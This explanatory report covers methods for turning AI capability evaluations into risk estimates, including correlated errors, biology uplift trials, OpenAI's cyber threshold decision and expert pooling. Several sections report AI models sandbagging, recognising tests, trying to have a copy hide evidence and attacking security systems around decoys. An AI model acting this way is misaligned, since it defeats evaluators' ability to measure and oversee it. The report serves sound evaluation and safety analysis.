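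The formula is only an approximation when test results are successes or failures. In the three-test example, the flaw produces a correlation of 0.58 between misses, so the three tests count as about 1.4 independent tests. Using 1.4 failures in the odds calculation gives 4.8%, reasonably close to the exact 5.6%. Nobody knows ρ for a group of AI evaluations, so an analyst should try several values. If the decision changes as ρ varies between 0.2 and 0.6, adding a test that uses a different method is more useful than repeating an existing one.

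### Where evaluations share their errors

The tasks are the most obvious source of shared error. If several teams use the same public benchmark, a wrong answer key or a missing kind of attack will affect all their results. Private tasks avoid this only if the teams writing them haven't all made the same assumption about how a criminal would proceed.

If OpenAI's elicitation guidance for evaluators omits an important technique, it could also lead every team to miss the same ability. Evaluators could reduce this risk by running the recommended set-up first and then using part of their budget to try a set-up of their own.

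Evaluators may also depend on the same restricted access. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave both CAISI and the UK institute a version close to the one it launched and a version that refused fewer cyber requests. If the training that reduced refusals also damaged the model's skills, both institutes could have underestimated those skills. Token limits can create a similar problem. GPT-5.5's performance was still improving at the UK institute's limits, so any team that used the same or lower limits would have missed some of its ability.

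AI judges can share errors too, even when they come from different companies, because they may have been trained on much of the same text. The two judges in the joint exercise on agents disagreed with the human annotators in about 23% and 28% of cases. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong about 6% of the time (0.23 × 0.28). An analyst who has human verdicts can count how often both judges are wrong on the same transcript. If both were wrong on 15% of transcripts, the correlation between their errors would be about 0.45, and the two judges would count as about 1.4 independent judges. A third judge from the same family of models would add little, but a person reading a sample of the transcripts might find errors the judges share.

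### Models that notice the test

A model that recognises a test could produce the same misleading result for every evaluator, whatever harness they used. The best-documented case is a sandbagging test in which Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a reason to score below 50% on a set of questions. The model still answered 99.6% correctly, but Apollo found signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of samples, against 0% in the comparison condition. According to OpenAI, some of the model's reasoning called the exercise a "sandbagging/deception eval".

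The honest answers are still some evidence. If GPT-5.5 had answered honestly only when it suspected a test, its accuracy should have dropped in the 48% of samples where it didn't write down such a suspicion. Even if every wrong answer came from those samples, its accuracy there would have been about 99%. But the model may have had suspicions that it didn't write down, so this argument isn't conclusive.

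Apollo's tests can also catch sandbagging. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed to avoid having its abilities removed. GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model that didn't sandbag on any of Apollo's sandbagging tasks. Because these tests have caught sandbagging before, a clean result has a useful likelihood ratio, but they caught it in models that were less likely to recognise a test. The share of all Apollo's samples with signs that the model suspected a test rose from 11.7% for an early version of GPT-5.3 Codex to 17.3% for GPT-5.4 and 22.1% for GPT-5.5.

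The comparison figure of 0% suggests that the incentive to underperform, rather than the questions, revealed that it was a test. That is mildly reassuring for ordinary capability tests, which contain no such incentive. But Apollo looked specifically for suspicion of an alignment test, and a model might recognise a hacking exercise as a test for other reasons.

In its review of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR warned that it could become more worried if future models behaved much better. Sol had reasoned about its test environment, and OpenAI had found cases inside the company where the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. If a later model showed almost no such behaviour, it might have improved or it might have learned to avoid detection. METR argues that traditional testing before release can't distinguish between these two possibilities, and that evaluators would need deep access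 to the developer's internal systems.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) soon reported a result of the kind METR had described. In an experiment with decoy targets, a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI regards this as evidence of better alignment, and it may well be. But a model that recognised the decoys would also leave them alone, and OpenAI gives no figure for how often Astra recognised them. Until someone measures that, Astra's result should count as weaker evidence of alignment than the drop from 56% to zero suggests.

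### A biology trial and the benchmarks

Evidence about a threshold often includes several kinds of study that can't be averaged together. One difficult case is whether AI helps untrained people do laboratory work that could contribute to a biological weapon. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the largest trial on this question, notes in a post for METR (2026) that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that, on eight sets of computer-based tasks, novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

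*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports much less alarming results from a trial in a real laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks, without instructions or help from staff. Three of the tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) formed the core of the work needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence.

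Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI succeeded somewhat more often at growing cells (69% against 55%), and those who succeeded did so about six days earlier. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a hierarchical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so its result is less convincing than one from a planned analysis.

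The trial was too small to rule out an important effect on the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. Given the rate they observed without AI, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

These percentages can serve as detection rates. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, a statistically nonsignificant result has a likelihood ratio of 0.64 / 0.95, or 0.67, for a doubling compared with no effect. Someone who had considered the two equally likely would lower the probability of a doubling only from 50% to 40%. For a tripling, the ratio is 0.28 and the probability falls to 22%. The evidence against a large effect is a little stronger because the group with AI completed the core tasks slightly less often.

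The trial's results are compatible with the benchmarks' because benchmarks test what a model knows when an expert has written the question, whereas the trial tested what beginners could do with a model's help. Zhang and colleagues found part of this gap between model knowledge and beginner performance even in computer-based tasks, where models working alone often did better than novices using them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image for the model to analyse, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

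Why AI helped so little matters for predicting how much newer models will help. A more accurate model could make a large difference if beginners failed because the advice was wrong, but it wouldn't change much if they failed mainly because they lacked practical skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. In one example, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method for joining them, while a 2026 model got both right.

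*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this, since more than half of the participants without AI learned to grow cells. But very few participants completed the whole sequence, which suggests that inexperience still gave some protection, at least within eight weeks.

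The trial used only mid-2025 models. The participants with AI received access to GPT-5 about two weeks, and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days, before the trial ended. No laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models appears to have been published, and the analysis of old conversations isn't a substitute for one. An analyst assessing a current model should therefore give the trial less weight.

The trial is weaker evidence about a 2026 model than about the mid-2025 models it tested. Suppose the 2026 model triples a novice's odds of success, and there is a 50% chance that the mid-2025 models already did so. The probability of the trial's non-significant result is then 0.5 × 0.27 + 0.5 × 0.95, or 0.61. If the 2026 model has no effect, and the older ones had none either, the probability is 0.95. The likelihood ratio is 0.61 / 0.95, or about 0.64, compared with 0.28 for the models in the trial. The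 ratio will move closer to 1 as newer models diverge from the old ones, and at 1 the trial would provide no information about them.

### The most alarming result or all the evidence

Evaluators disagree about whether to act on the most alarming credible result or on all the evidence. Bova and colleagues use the highest level of danger at which any test succeeds, even if other tests fail, because evaluators want to notice a dangerous ability as early as possible. Barnett and Thiergart also favour caution. They would let regulators halt development if the reasons for trusting the failures were inadequate.

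Righetti wants policymakers to consider all the available evidence. He thinks the laboratory trial was informative partly because it surprised most of the experts who had made forecasts, and several people lowered their risk estimates as a result. Someone who looked only at the most alarming finding would have ignored the trial. But Righetti also doesn't want risk assessments to rely on trials alone, because trials may underestimate what people could do with more practice or better tools.

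When evaluators act on the most alarming result, false alarms accumulate across tests. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, ten independent tests have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. If checking every success cuts the rate to 0.1%, that chance falls to about 1%. Acting on the most alarming result is therefore reasonable for checked successes but not for raw scores. Averaging the results instead can hide a real success.

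Likelihood ratios allow the analyst to use all the evidence without treating every result as equally important. What to do about the resulting probability depends on the cost of each error. Let F be the cost of protecting a system that didn't need it and M the cost of failing to protect one that did. Protection is worthwhile if the probability that the system has crossed the threshold is higher than:

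F / (F + M)

If missing a danger is 20 times as bad as adding needless protection, the developer should add protection when the probability of danger is above 1/21, or 4.8%. For the invented Model X, that probability is 0.8% after three failures if the teams' errors are unrelated, so protection isn't needed. Allowing for the possible shared flaw raises it to 5.6%, so the developer should add the protection. The test results are the same in both cases, so the decision depends on an assumption about the teams' errors that readers couldn't check from the published scores.

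F and M are hard to estimate, and different groups bear them. Needless protection delays products and can stop honest users from doing useful work. If the developer fails to protect a dangerous system, the people harmed may never have used it. A developer that counted only its own losses would therefore set the cut-off too high. One way to correct for this is to require protection some distance below the threshold, as the EU's Code of Practice does with its safety margins.

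The harm from missing a threshold crossing also depends on whether the developer can reverse the decision. Righetti accepts that a company might run a somewhat higher risk for a few months during a trial, provided misuse is unlikely and the company can tighten the safeguards later. That argument doesn't hold if the company has published the model's weights. His trial cost $1.9 million and needed a team of four for more than a year, so he suggests running such trials about twice a year instead of before every release. He also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because building them takes months. In practice, his position is fairly close to that of people who would act on the first credible warning.

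### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI faced this choice in August 2026. Under its Preparedness Framework, the internal policy that sets its thresholds, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days (previously unknown flaws) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

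A few months earlier, OpenAI had decided that GPT-5.5 was below this level. The model had passed 14 of the 15 scenarios in OpenAI's simulated networks, but those networks contained the sort of weaknesses that attackers commonly find. OpenAI also had the model search for flaws in real, widely used software, including browsers, for several days at a time. It found credible leads but never produced a complete working attack, which OpenAI counted as evidence that it had not reached the Critical level. This failure was more informative than a score alone, because reviewers could see that the model struggled to choose the best leads and turn crashes into usable exploits.

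Astra did better, and OpenAI acted before it had finished testing. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, explains that the company could not rule out the Critical level, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would also slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model.

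The evidence in OpenAI's September announcement varies in strength. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. Because those flaws were public, Astra might have seen the solutions in training, so even a less capable model could have scored 100%. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. These flaws had become public between June and August. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and used fewer tokens.

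During this test, Astra also found and used two zero-days. It probably didn't learn these from its training data, since OpenAI was still reporting them to the software's maintainers. In separate expert-led assessments, Astra built an attack that broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user administrator access. As evidence, these attacks are similar to the checked success in the Model X example, because a model without the ability has few ways to produce a working attack.

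The results still don't match the definition exactly. The first route to Critical requires success in "many" critical systems without human intervention, but OpenAI describes results for a few pieces of software and doesn't explain how much the experts guided the model. The announcement includes no findings from outside evaluators, so readers have to trust OpenAI's own checks. Success on a few systems plausibly implies success on many, since browsers and operating systems are among the hardest targets, but the results don't show this directly.

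As a precaution, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release and planned to give only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber features at first. It also warned users that the additional checks could interrupt legitimate work, including work by people defending their own systems. If Astra had turned out to be below the threshold, these delays and interruptions would have brought little benefit. But if OpenAI had waited for proof across many systems, a model that could break into browsers would have remained under weaker controls in the meantime. OpenAI published no probability on either date, so outsiders can see that its evidence grew over those 25 days but not how likely it thought the Critical level was when it first paused the work.

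## Turning combined capability results into a risk estimate

If Model X has crossed a capability threshold, its developer knows it should add protection, but it doesn't know how many people fraudsters would cheat with the agent or how much money they would take. To estimate this, an analyst describes a risk scenario, which is a path from the system's use to the harm, and splits it into quantifiable factors.

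The table gives such a chain for the invented Model X, assuming that fraudsters make a million attempts a year with the released product.

| Factor for Model X (invented) | Value | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud attempts in a year | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 attempts |
| Share that pass the safeguards | 5% | 50,000 |
| Share of those that the agent completes | 56% | 28,000 |
| Share of those that defraud someone | 2% | 560 victims |
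| Average loss per victim | $1,000 | $560,000 |

The 56% is the random-effects mean of the four evaluations. With the highest credible score, 64%, the estimate rises to 640 victims and $640,000.

The other factors need as much care as the capability score. All four teams tested Model X with its safeguards off, so the effect of safeguards enters the chain only once, in the 5%. The 2% covers the gap between simulation and reality, because an agent can complete a simulated fraud that would not fool a real person. "Attempt" also has to mean the same thing in every row. If the million attempts are single messages and the 56% is a success rate for whole conversations, the product is meaningless.

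The total of 560 victims may include people who would have lost their money anyway. If the same fraudsters would have cheated 160 of them by other means, Model X adds 400 victims. This added risk, or uplift, is usually what matters in deciding whether to release a system.

### Building the chain

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, set out six steps for estimating risk: define the scenarios, split them into factors, estimate the risk without AI, choose measurable indicators of AI capability, have experts map the indicators to the factors, and combine the results. Murray, Quarks and colleagues applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). One of these, a ransomware attack on a small firm, illustrates each step.

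A scenario specifies an attacker, a target and a type of attack. These combine in hundreds of ways, so the team kept scenarios that were realistic, historically common and likely to get worse with AI. In the ransomware scenario, a group of about ten criminals breaks into a small or medium-sized firm through a flaw in its public web software. The group copies and encrypts the firm's data, then demands a ransom.

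The team splits the risk into four factors:

expected damage in a year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The probability that an attack succeeds is itself the product of the probabilities of its steps. The team took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 attacker goals, such as getting into a network or moving through it, and kept only the goals whose failure would end the attack. Each probability assumes that the previous step has succeeded, so an attack with six steps, each with an 80% chance, works about 26% of the time. If an attacker can try two independent routes to the same goal, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). For routes with chances of 30% and 20%, that is 44%.

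The baseline is the risk if attackers got no real help from AI. Criminals don't publish statistics, so even the number of attackers has to be estimated from a series of guesses. Murray and colleagues started with about 700 affiliates, criminals who use ransomware that others have built, and assumed that 200 of these were ten-person groups. They estimated that 40% of the groups attack firms of the right size, that 40% of those both copy and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through software flaws. That leaves about ten groups. The estimate ranged from one group, with all the uncertain shares set low, to 40, with all of them set high.

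Published attack counts were hard to use. One source gives 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, or roughly 500 a day for each person the team believed was involved. The team suspects such figures count each phishing email or scan as an attack. It instead estimated 200 serious attempts per group per year, with a range of 75 to 500.

An expert reviewed each baseline. To test whether reviews catch errors, the team put false values and made-up reasons into three of twelve estimates, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and planted errors may be easier to spot than unintentional ones.

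The team considered more than 20 cyber benchmarks as indicators of capability and kept two. Cybench has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The team wanted tests that current models hadn't mastered, that other researchers trusted, and whose tasks it could rank by difficulty. Neither benchmark measures social engineering, such as persuading someone to click on a link, although several scenarios depend on it. Model X's evaluations cover this gap better because they include fraud tasks.

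Experts then estimate how each factor changes with capability. For example, they might see the hardest task that an AI system can reliably solve and estimate the probability that a criminal group with full access to that system would break into a firm's network. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They answer alone, discuss the answers as a group, and then answer again. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, one scenario requires 50 sets of estimates from each expert in each round.

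This reliance on judgement is uncomfortable, but there are few alternatives. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier SaferAI paper, notes that many AI risks have no historical precedent and that the US nuclear regulator also uses expert estimates.

The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. In each round, a computer picks one expert at random, with equal probability, draws a random value for every factor from the ranges that expert gave, and multiplies the values. All the values in a round come from the same expert because someone who expects more attackers may also expect more damage. The spread of the results over many rounds shows how uncertain the total is.

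### What the nine cyber models estimated

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated annual damage was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. The largest proportional increase was for amateur criminals who use phishing to redirect invoice payments. The estimates were higher still for a hypothetical AI system that could solve every task in both benchmarks. In some scenarios AI mainly increased the number of attackers, and in others it mainly raised the chance of success or the damage.

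These results depend heavily on who made the estimates. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed estimated only the ransomware scenario for small firms. For the other eight scenarios, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, play five different experts. On the ransomware scenario, which both the humans and the model estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Once the factors were multiplied, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the model's.

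The estimated risk fell in two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large firms. The language model's explanation was that current AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers. But its ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. Cutting off the high end of a lopsided range lowers its mean even if the best guess stays the same, so part of the apparent fall may have nothing to do with AI.

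The human experts became less certain as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Their results were so lopsided that the mean damage was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated values. In a lognormal distribution, where the logarithms follow a bell curve, that happens only if the 95% range runs from one-fourteenth of the median or less to 14 times the median or more.

In their models, Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities and that defenders don't improve. The first assumption raises the estimates, and the second probably does too. The team advises against using the numbers for decisions but thinks they can help to show which risks to work on first. The estimates for the eight scenarios that rely on one language model's judgement may not be reliable enough even for that. The AI systems the team treated as state of the art are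 also about a year old.

### A bioterrorism estimate built on one finding

Epidemics caused by terrorists, unlike ransomware attacks, are too rare to count, so Luca Righetti's 2025 GovAI report, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, starts from a hypothetical finding. Suppose AI increased the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also produced significant results in a study of operational risk. Righetti concludes that the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%.

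He equates this with about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion in damage at $12 million per death. If the 10,000 refers to the increase of half a percentage point, each epidemic would kill about two million people.

For fraud, the expected value is close to the harm in a typical year, but for an epidemic it is not. If the chain for Model X is right, a typical year will have roughly 560 fraud victims. With a 0.6% annual probability, more than 99% of years would have no such epidemic, and the remaining years would be catastrophic. Readers need to see the probability and the size of the harm separately, because the expected value of 10,000 deaths a year is far from the death toll in either kind of year.

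Subject experts and forecasters who reviewed the work gave similar median ranges, all with high uncertainty. They had already seen Righetti's reasoning, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had made their estimates without it.

His indicator is closer to the harm than SaferAI's benchmarks because it measures what people can do with AI's help. The laboratory trial of novices with mid-2025 models roughly tests whether the condition has been met. Participants with AI completed the core tasks slightly less often than those without it, and a standard 95% interval for the difference is about −10 to +7 percentage points. If those tasks are a fair substitute for making a virus like influenza, the trial is evidence that mid-2025 models did not produce a 10-point rise, though it is weaker evidence about 2026 models.

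### How uncertainty multiplies

Suppose the share of attempts that pass Model X's safeguards could be three times higher or lower than 5%. The share of completed frauds that find a victim could also be wrong by a factor of 3, and the completion rate by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, the analyst adds the squares of their logarithms, takes the square root and converts back:

combined factor = exp(√((ln 3)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 1.5)²)) = exp(1.61) ≈ 5

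The estimate of 560 victims then has a range of about 110 to 2,800. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the factors multiply to 3 × 3 × 1.5 = 13.5, and the range becomes about 40 to 7,600. The errors are probably partly correlated, which would put the range between these two. For example, if skilled fraudsters are more common than the analyst thinks, more attempts will pass the safeguards and more completed frauds will find a victim.

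The same formula shows which measurements would help most. If further testing established the completion rate exactly, the combined factor would fall only from 5.0 to 4.7. Reducing the uncertainty about safeguards from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5 would lower it to 3.5. A developer with money for one more study of Model X should therefore test the safeguards rather than run a fifth capability evaluation. The choice between 56% and 64% changes the estimate by only 14%.

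The calculation so far assumes exactly one million attempts. If that number could also be wrong by a factor of 3, the combined uncertainty would be a factor of 7.

The best guess of 560 victims is also lower than the average outcome, because the range extends much further above it than below it. If the errors are independent and lognormal, and the factors describe 95% ranges, the median is 560 but the mean is about 780. A developer comparing expected losses with the cost of better safeguards should use the mean.

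### Pooling experts' probabilities

Suppose three experts estimate the probability that fraudsters will find a general way round Model X's safeguards within a year. They answer 1%, 5% and 30%. The ordinary mean is 12%. The analyst could instead convert each probability to odds, multiply the three odds, take the cube root and convert back:

(0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.4286)^(1/3) = 0.061, or a probability of 5.8%

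This is the geometric mean of odds. A developer that acts on probabilities above 10% would add protection using the first method but not the second.

The ordinary mean makes sense if one of the experts is probably right and the analyst can't tell which. SaferAI's simulation works this way when it picks an expert at random. The mean also preserves a warning from one well-informed person, but it gives the highest estimate a lot of influence. Here, the expert who answered 30% accounts for 10 of the mean's 12 percentage points.

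The geometric mean of odds is easier to defend when the experts have seen the same evidence and weighed it differently. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), suggests logarithmic pooling for this situation. For a yes-or-no event with equally weighted experts, this is the same as the geometric mean of odds.

One advantage of the geometric method is that it gives the same result whether the experts update on new evidence before or after pooling. For a finding with a likelihood ratio of 10, that result is 38%. The ordinary mean gives 42% if each expert updates first and 58% if the analyst pools first. The drawback of the geometric method is that one very confident expert can pull the result down. If the lowest estimate were 0.01% instead of 1%, the geometric method would give 1.3% before the new finding, while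 the mean would hardly change.

Neither average is right if the experts have independent evidence. In Lohn's example, two such experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 15% and 20%. Combining their estimates with Bayes' theorem gives 4.2%, which is lower than either. This happens because the calculation starts from 50%, so each expert counts as having found evidence against a catastrophe. If both experts had started from 5%, their estimates would reflect evidence for a catastrophe, and the same method would give 46%. To combine independent experts this way, an analyst has to ask what each believed before seeing the evidence.

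Performance weighting, which the risk analyst Roger Cooke developed, gives more weight to experts who do better on test questions in their field to which the analyst knows the answers. The experts answer with ranges, and they score well if the truth falls inside those ranges as often as they claimed it would and the ranges are narrow enough to be useful. With weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, the three estimates for Model X average 5.1%. Reversing the weights would raise the average to 19.6%.

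The method works only if skill on the test questions carries over to the real question. That is a serious problem for new AI risks, where few similar questions have known answers. Some check on the experts is still worthwhile, because they differ in how well they judge their own uncertainty. Murray and colleagues measured whether each of the nine experts in the ransomware study gave wider ranges when their answers were further from the group's average. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across the experts. This suggests that some experts' ranges deserve more trust than others', though it doesn't show who was right, since the whole group could have been wrong.

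### Objections to multiplying guesses

A critic might prefer to show experts everything known about a system and ask how much damage it will do. Experts could then allow for factors the chain leaves out, such as more criminals adopting an attack once it proves profitable, or firms improving their defences after losing money. Small errors in the chain's probabilities also compound if they are in the same direction. If experts set each of ten probabilities 10% too low, the product will be 65% too low.

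Murray and colleagues accept that splitting a step into narrower questions involves a trade-off. Narrower questions are easier to answer and to match with benchmarks, but splitting a step can leave out routes that an expert would have included without thinking about them, and each expert may imagine a different attack. The team therefore avoids splitting a step when data exist for its outcome but not for its parts.

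A chain shows where experts disagree and which safeguard would reduce the harm most, which a single direct estimate does not. Asking experts for both seems best. If the chain for Model X gives 560 victims and the experts' direct estimate is 5,000, the analyst should look for a path to harm that the chain leaves out before publishing either number.

Assuming independence can cause large errors even when every average is correct. Suppose skilled fraudsters make 10% of the attempts with Model X. They pass the safeguards 32% of the time and find a victim for 11% of the frauds they complete. For everyone else, the figures are 2% and 1%. Averaged over all attempts, these rates are 5% and 2%, as in the chain. But the two groups would defraud about 2,070 people instead of 560, because most of the completed frauds come from skilled fraudsters.

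The analyst can avoid this mistake by estimating each factor only among attempts that reach that stage. In this example, 7.4% of completed frauds find a victim. General statistics on how often scams succeed could easily give the wrong figure.

A shared blind spot in the capability results is harder to fix, because it lowers the estimate in every scenario that uses the scores. Murray and colleagues haven't yet included this possibility in their models, but they expect it would outweigh every other source of uncertainty if they did.

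The third worry is false precision. A loss estimate of $560,000 looks exact, although several of its factors are guesses. The analyst should round it and always show the range. Replacing it with "moderate risk" would only hide the guesses. A number can also be proved wrong, which is useful. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and no such increase occurs, its makers know they have to revise it.

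Nuclear safety offers some encouragement. The American regulator's first full probabilistic study of reactor accidents, in 1975, was heavily criticised, and the regulator withdrew part of its support in early 1979. But the study had drawn attention to the kind of minor failures that led to the Three Mile Island accident a few months later. The comparison is limited because a reactor, unlike a criminal, doesn't change its behaviour to get round safety measures.

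### Estimates without a single probability

Lohn argues that a single probability mixes up randomness and ignorance. Suppose a die has three visible faces, one with a star and two blank, and three hidden faces. Someone going by the visible faces would put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3. Only one of the six faces is known to have a star, but as many as four could. Lohn calls the 1/6 Belief, which is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and the 4/6 Plausibility, which is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. The gap between them represents ignorance.

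Two people who give very different probabilities may therefore disagree less than they appear to. In one study, a sceptical group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could have had the same Belief in a catastrophe, 0.05%. Their probabilities would then differ because the sceptics saw strong evidence against a catastrophe and the concerned group saw almost none. The groups' stated reasons suggest that their Beliefs did differ, but nobody had asked them the questions needed to confirm this.

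He recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability but also ask how strong the evidence is for the harm and how strong it is against it. These questions cost little and could reveal a lot. Combining the answers is more difficult, as the results for his two experts show:

| What the experts' 15% and 20% leave over | Combination rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 32% | 100% |
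| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |
| The same certainty, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster's | 7.8% | 58% |

When experts conflict, Dempster's rule removes the conflict and scales up what is left, while Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance. Belief ranges from 3% to 32% in the table even though the experts' original numbers never change. Lohn admits that the rules can give strange results and that the inputs are still guesses.

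Lohn's approach is most useful for unprecedented harms, such as the epidemic in Righetti's report. It adds less for Model X because fraud is common enough to collect statistics on, and he thinks ordinary methods often work for cyber intrusions. It can also leave a decision unsettled. For example, a developer that adds protection when the probability of danger is above 4.8% gets no clear answer from a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. That may be the right result if the missing evidence could support either decision.

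Describing risk in graded words is a simpler way to avoid a misleading single figure. Murray and colleagues describe a scheme by Wisakanto and colleagues that has ten levels of risk and uses likelihood bands that span orders of magnitude. With tenfold bands, an analyst might write that fraudsters using Model X would probably cheat hundreds of people a year, and possibly thousands. The estimates of 560 and 640 should fall in the same band, and they do, because the difference between them is tiny compared with the uncertainty.

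Each grade needs a numerical definition, since one reader may take "unlikely" to mean 1% and another 30%. The analyst should also print the range beside the grade, because totals of 950 and 1,050 victims are practically the same but would fall on either side of a grade boundary. The report should state which product and users the factors describe, since the 5% and the 2% could both be different in another country.

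## Revising the estimate for a new region or deployment

The developer of the invented Model X now wants to offer it in a second region, where most people speak a different language. The estimate of 560 victims and $560,000 in annual losses is for the original market, and only some of its factors will hold in the new region. Repeating every evaluation would be slow and expensive, but reusing the old figure would mean assuming that nothing relevant had changed.

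### Which factors a change affects

The analyst lists every difference between the old deployment and the new one, then marks which factors in the risk chain each difference could change.

| What changes | Possible effect on the risk chain | How to get a new value |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Weakens or strengthens the safeguards; makes the agent better or worse at the task | Attack the product and rerun the capability tasks in that language |
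| Users | Changes the number of attempts and the mix of requests | Use forecasts and records from similar products |
| Attackers | Changes the number of attempts and the skill behind them | Ask local police, banks and fraud researchers |
| Tools | Lets the agent finish more tasks or reach more people | Rerun the capability tasks with the new tools |
| Computing budget | Lets the agent finish longer tasks; changes the cost of an attempt | Rerun the capability tasks at the new limit |
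| Safeguards | Changes the share of attempts that pass | Attack the new configuration |
| Local protections | Changes how many completed frauds find a victim, and how much each victim loses | Use data on payments, refunds and reported scams |
| Law | Changes what counts as harm, what deters attackers and how far the developer may monitor users | Ask local lawyers |

A single change can give reasons to both raise and lower the estimate. For example, more requests may get past the filters in an unfamiliar language, but the agent may also be worse at fraud in that language.

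The analyst either measures each factor again or writes down why the old value still holds. Model X's completion rate of 56% comes from tests with the safeguards off, so new filters don't affect it. But if the four teams ran all their tasks in English, that rate is weak evidence about fraud in another language.

Raising the completion rate to 100% would increase the estimate by a factor of only 1.8, but the share of attempts that pass the safeguards could in principle rise twentyfold from its current 5%. The developer should therefore test the safeguards first, as in the original market.

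Detecting a difference between languages doesn't take a huge study. If 5% of 200 attacks pass in the old language and 15% of 200 pass in the new one, the gap is 3.4 standard errors. With the same rates but only 50 attacks in each language, the gap would be 1.7 standard errors, and the developer couldn't rule out chance.

The new tests also have to resemble the new use. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) advises evaluators to match the prompts, interaction style and task difficulty to real use as far as practical. For a messaging app, that includes slang, spelling mistakes and sentences that mix two languages.

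### Safeguards in ten languages

Before February 2025, government institutes ran a joint exercise that shows how unevenly safeguards can carry over. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the full results. Singapore's institute led the work, with partners from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), and published the scores under the names Model A and Model B without revealing which was which.

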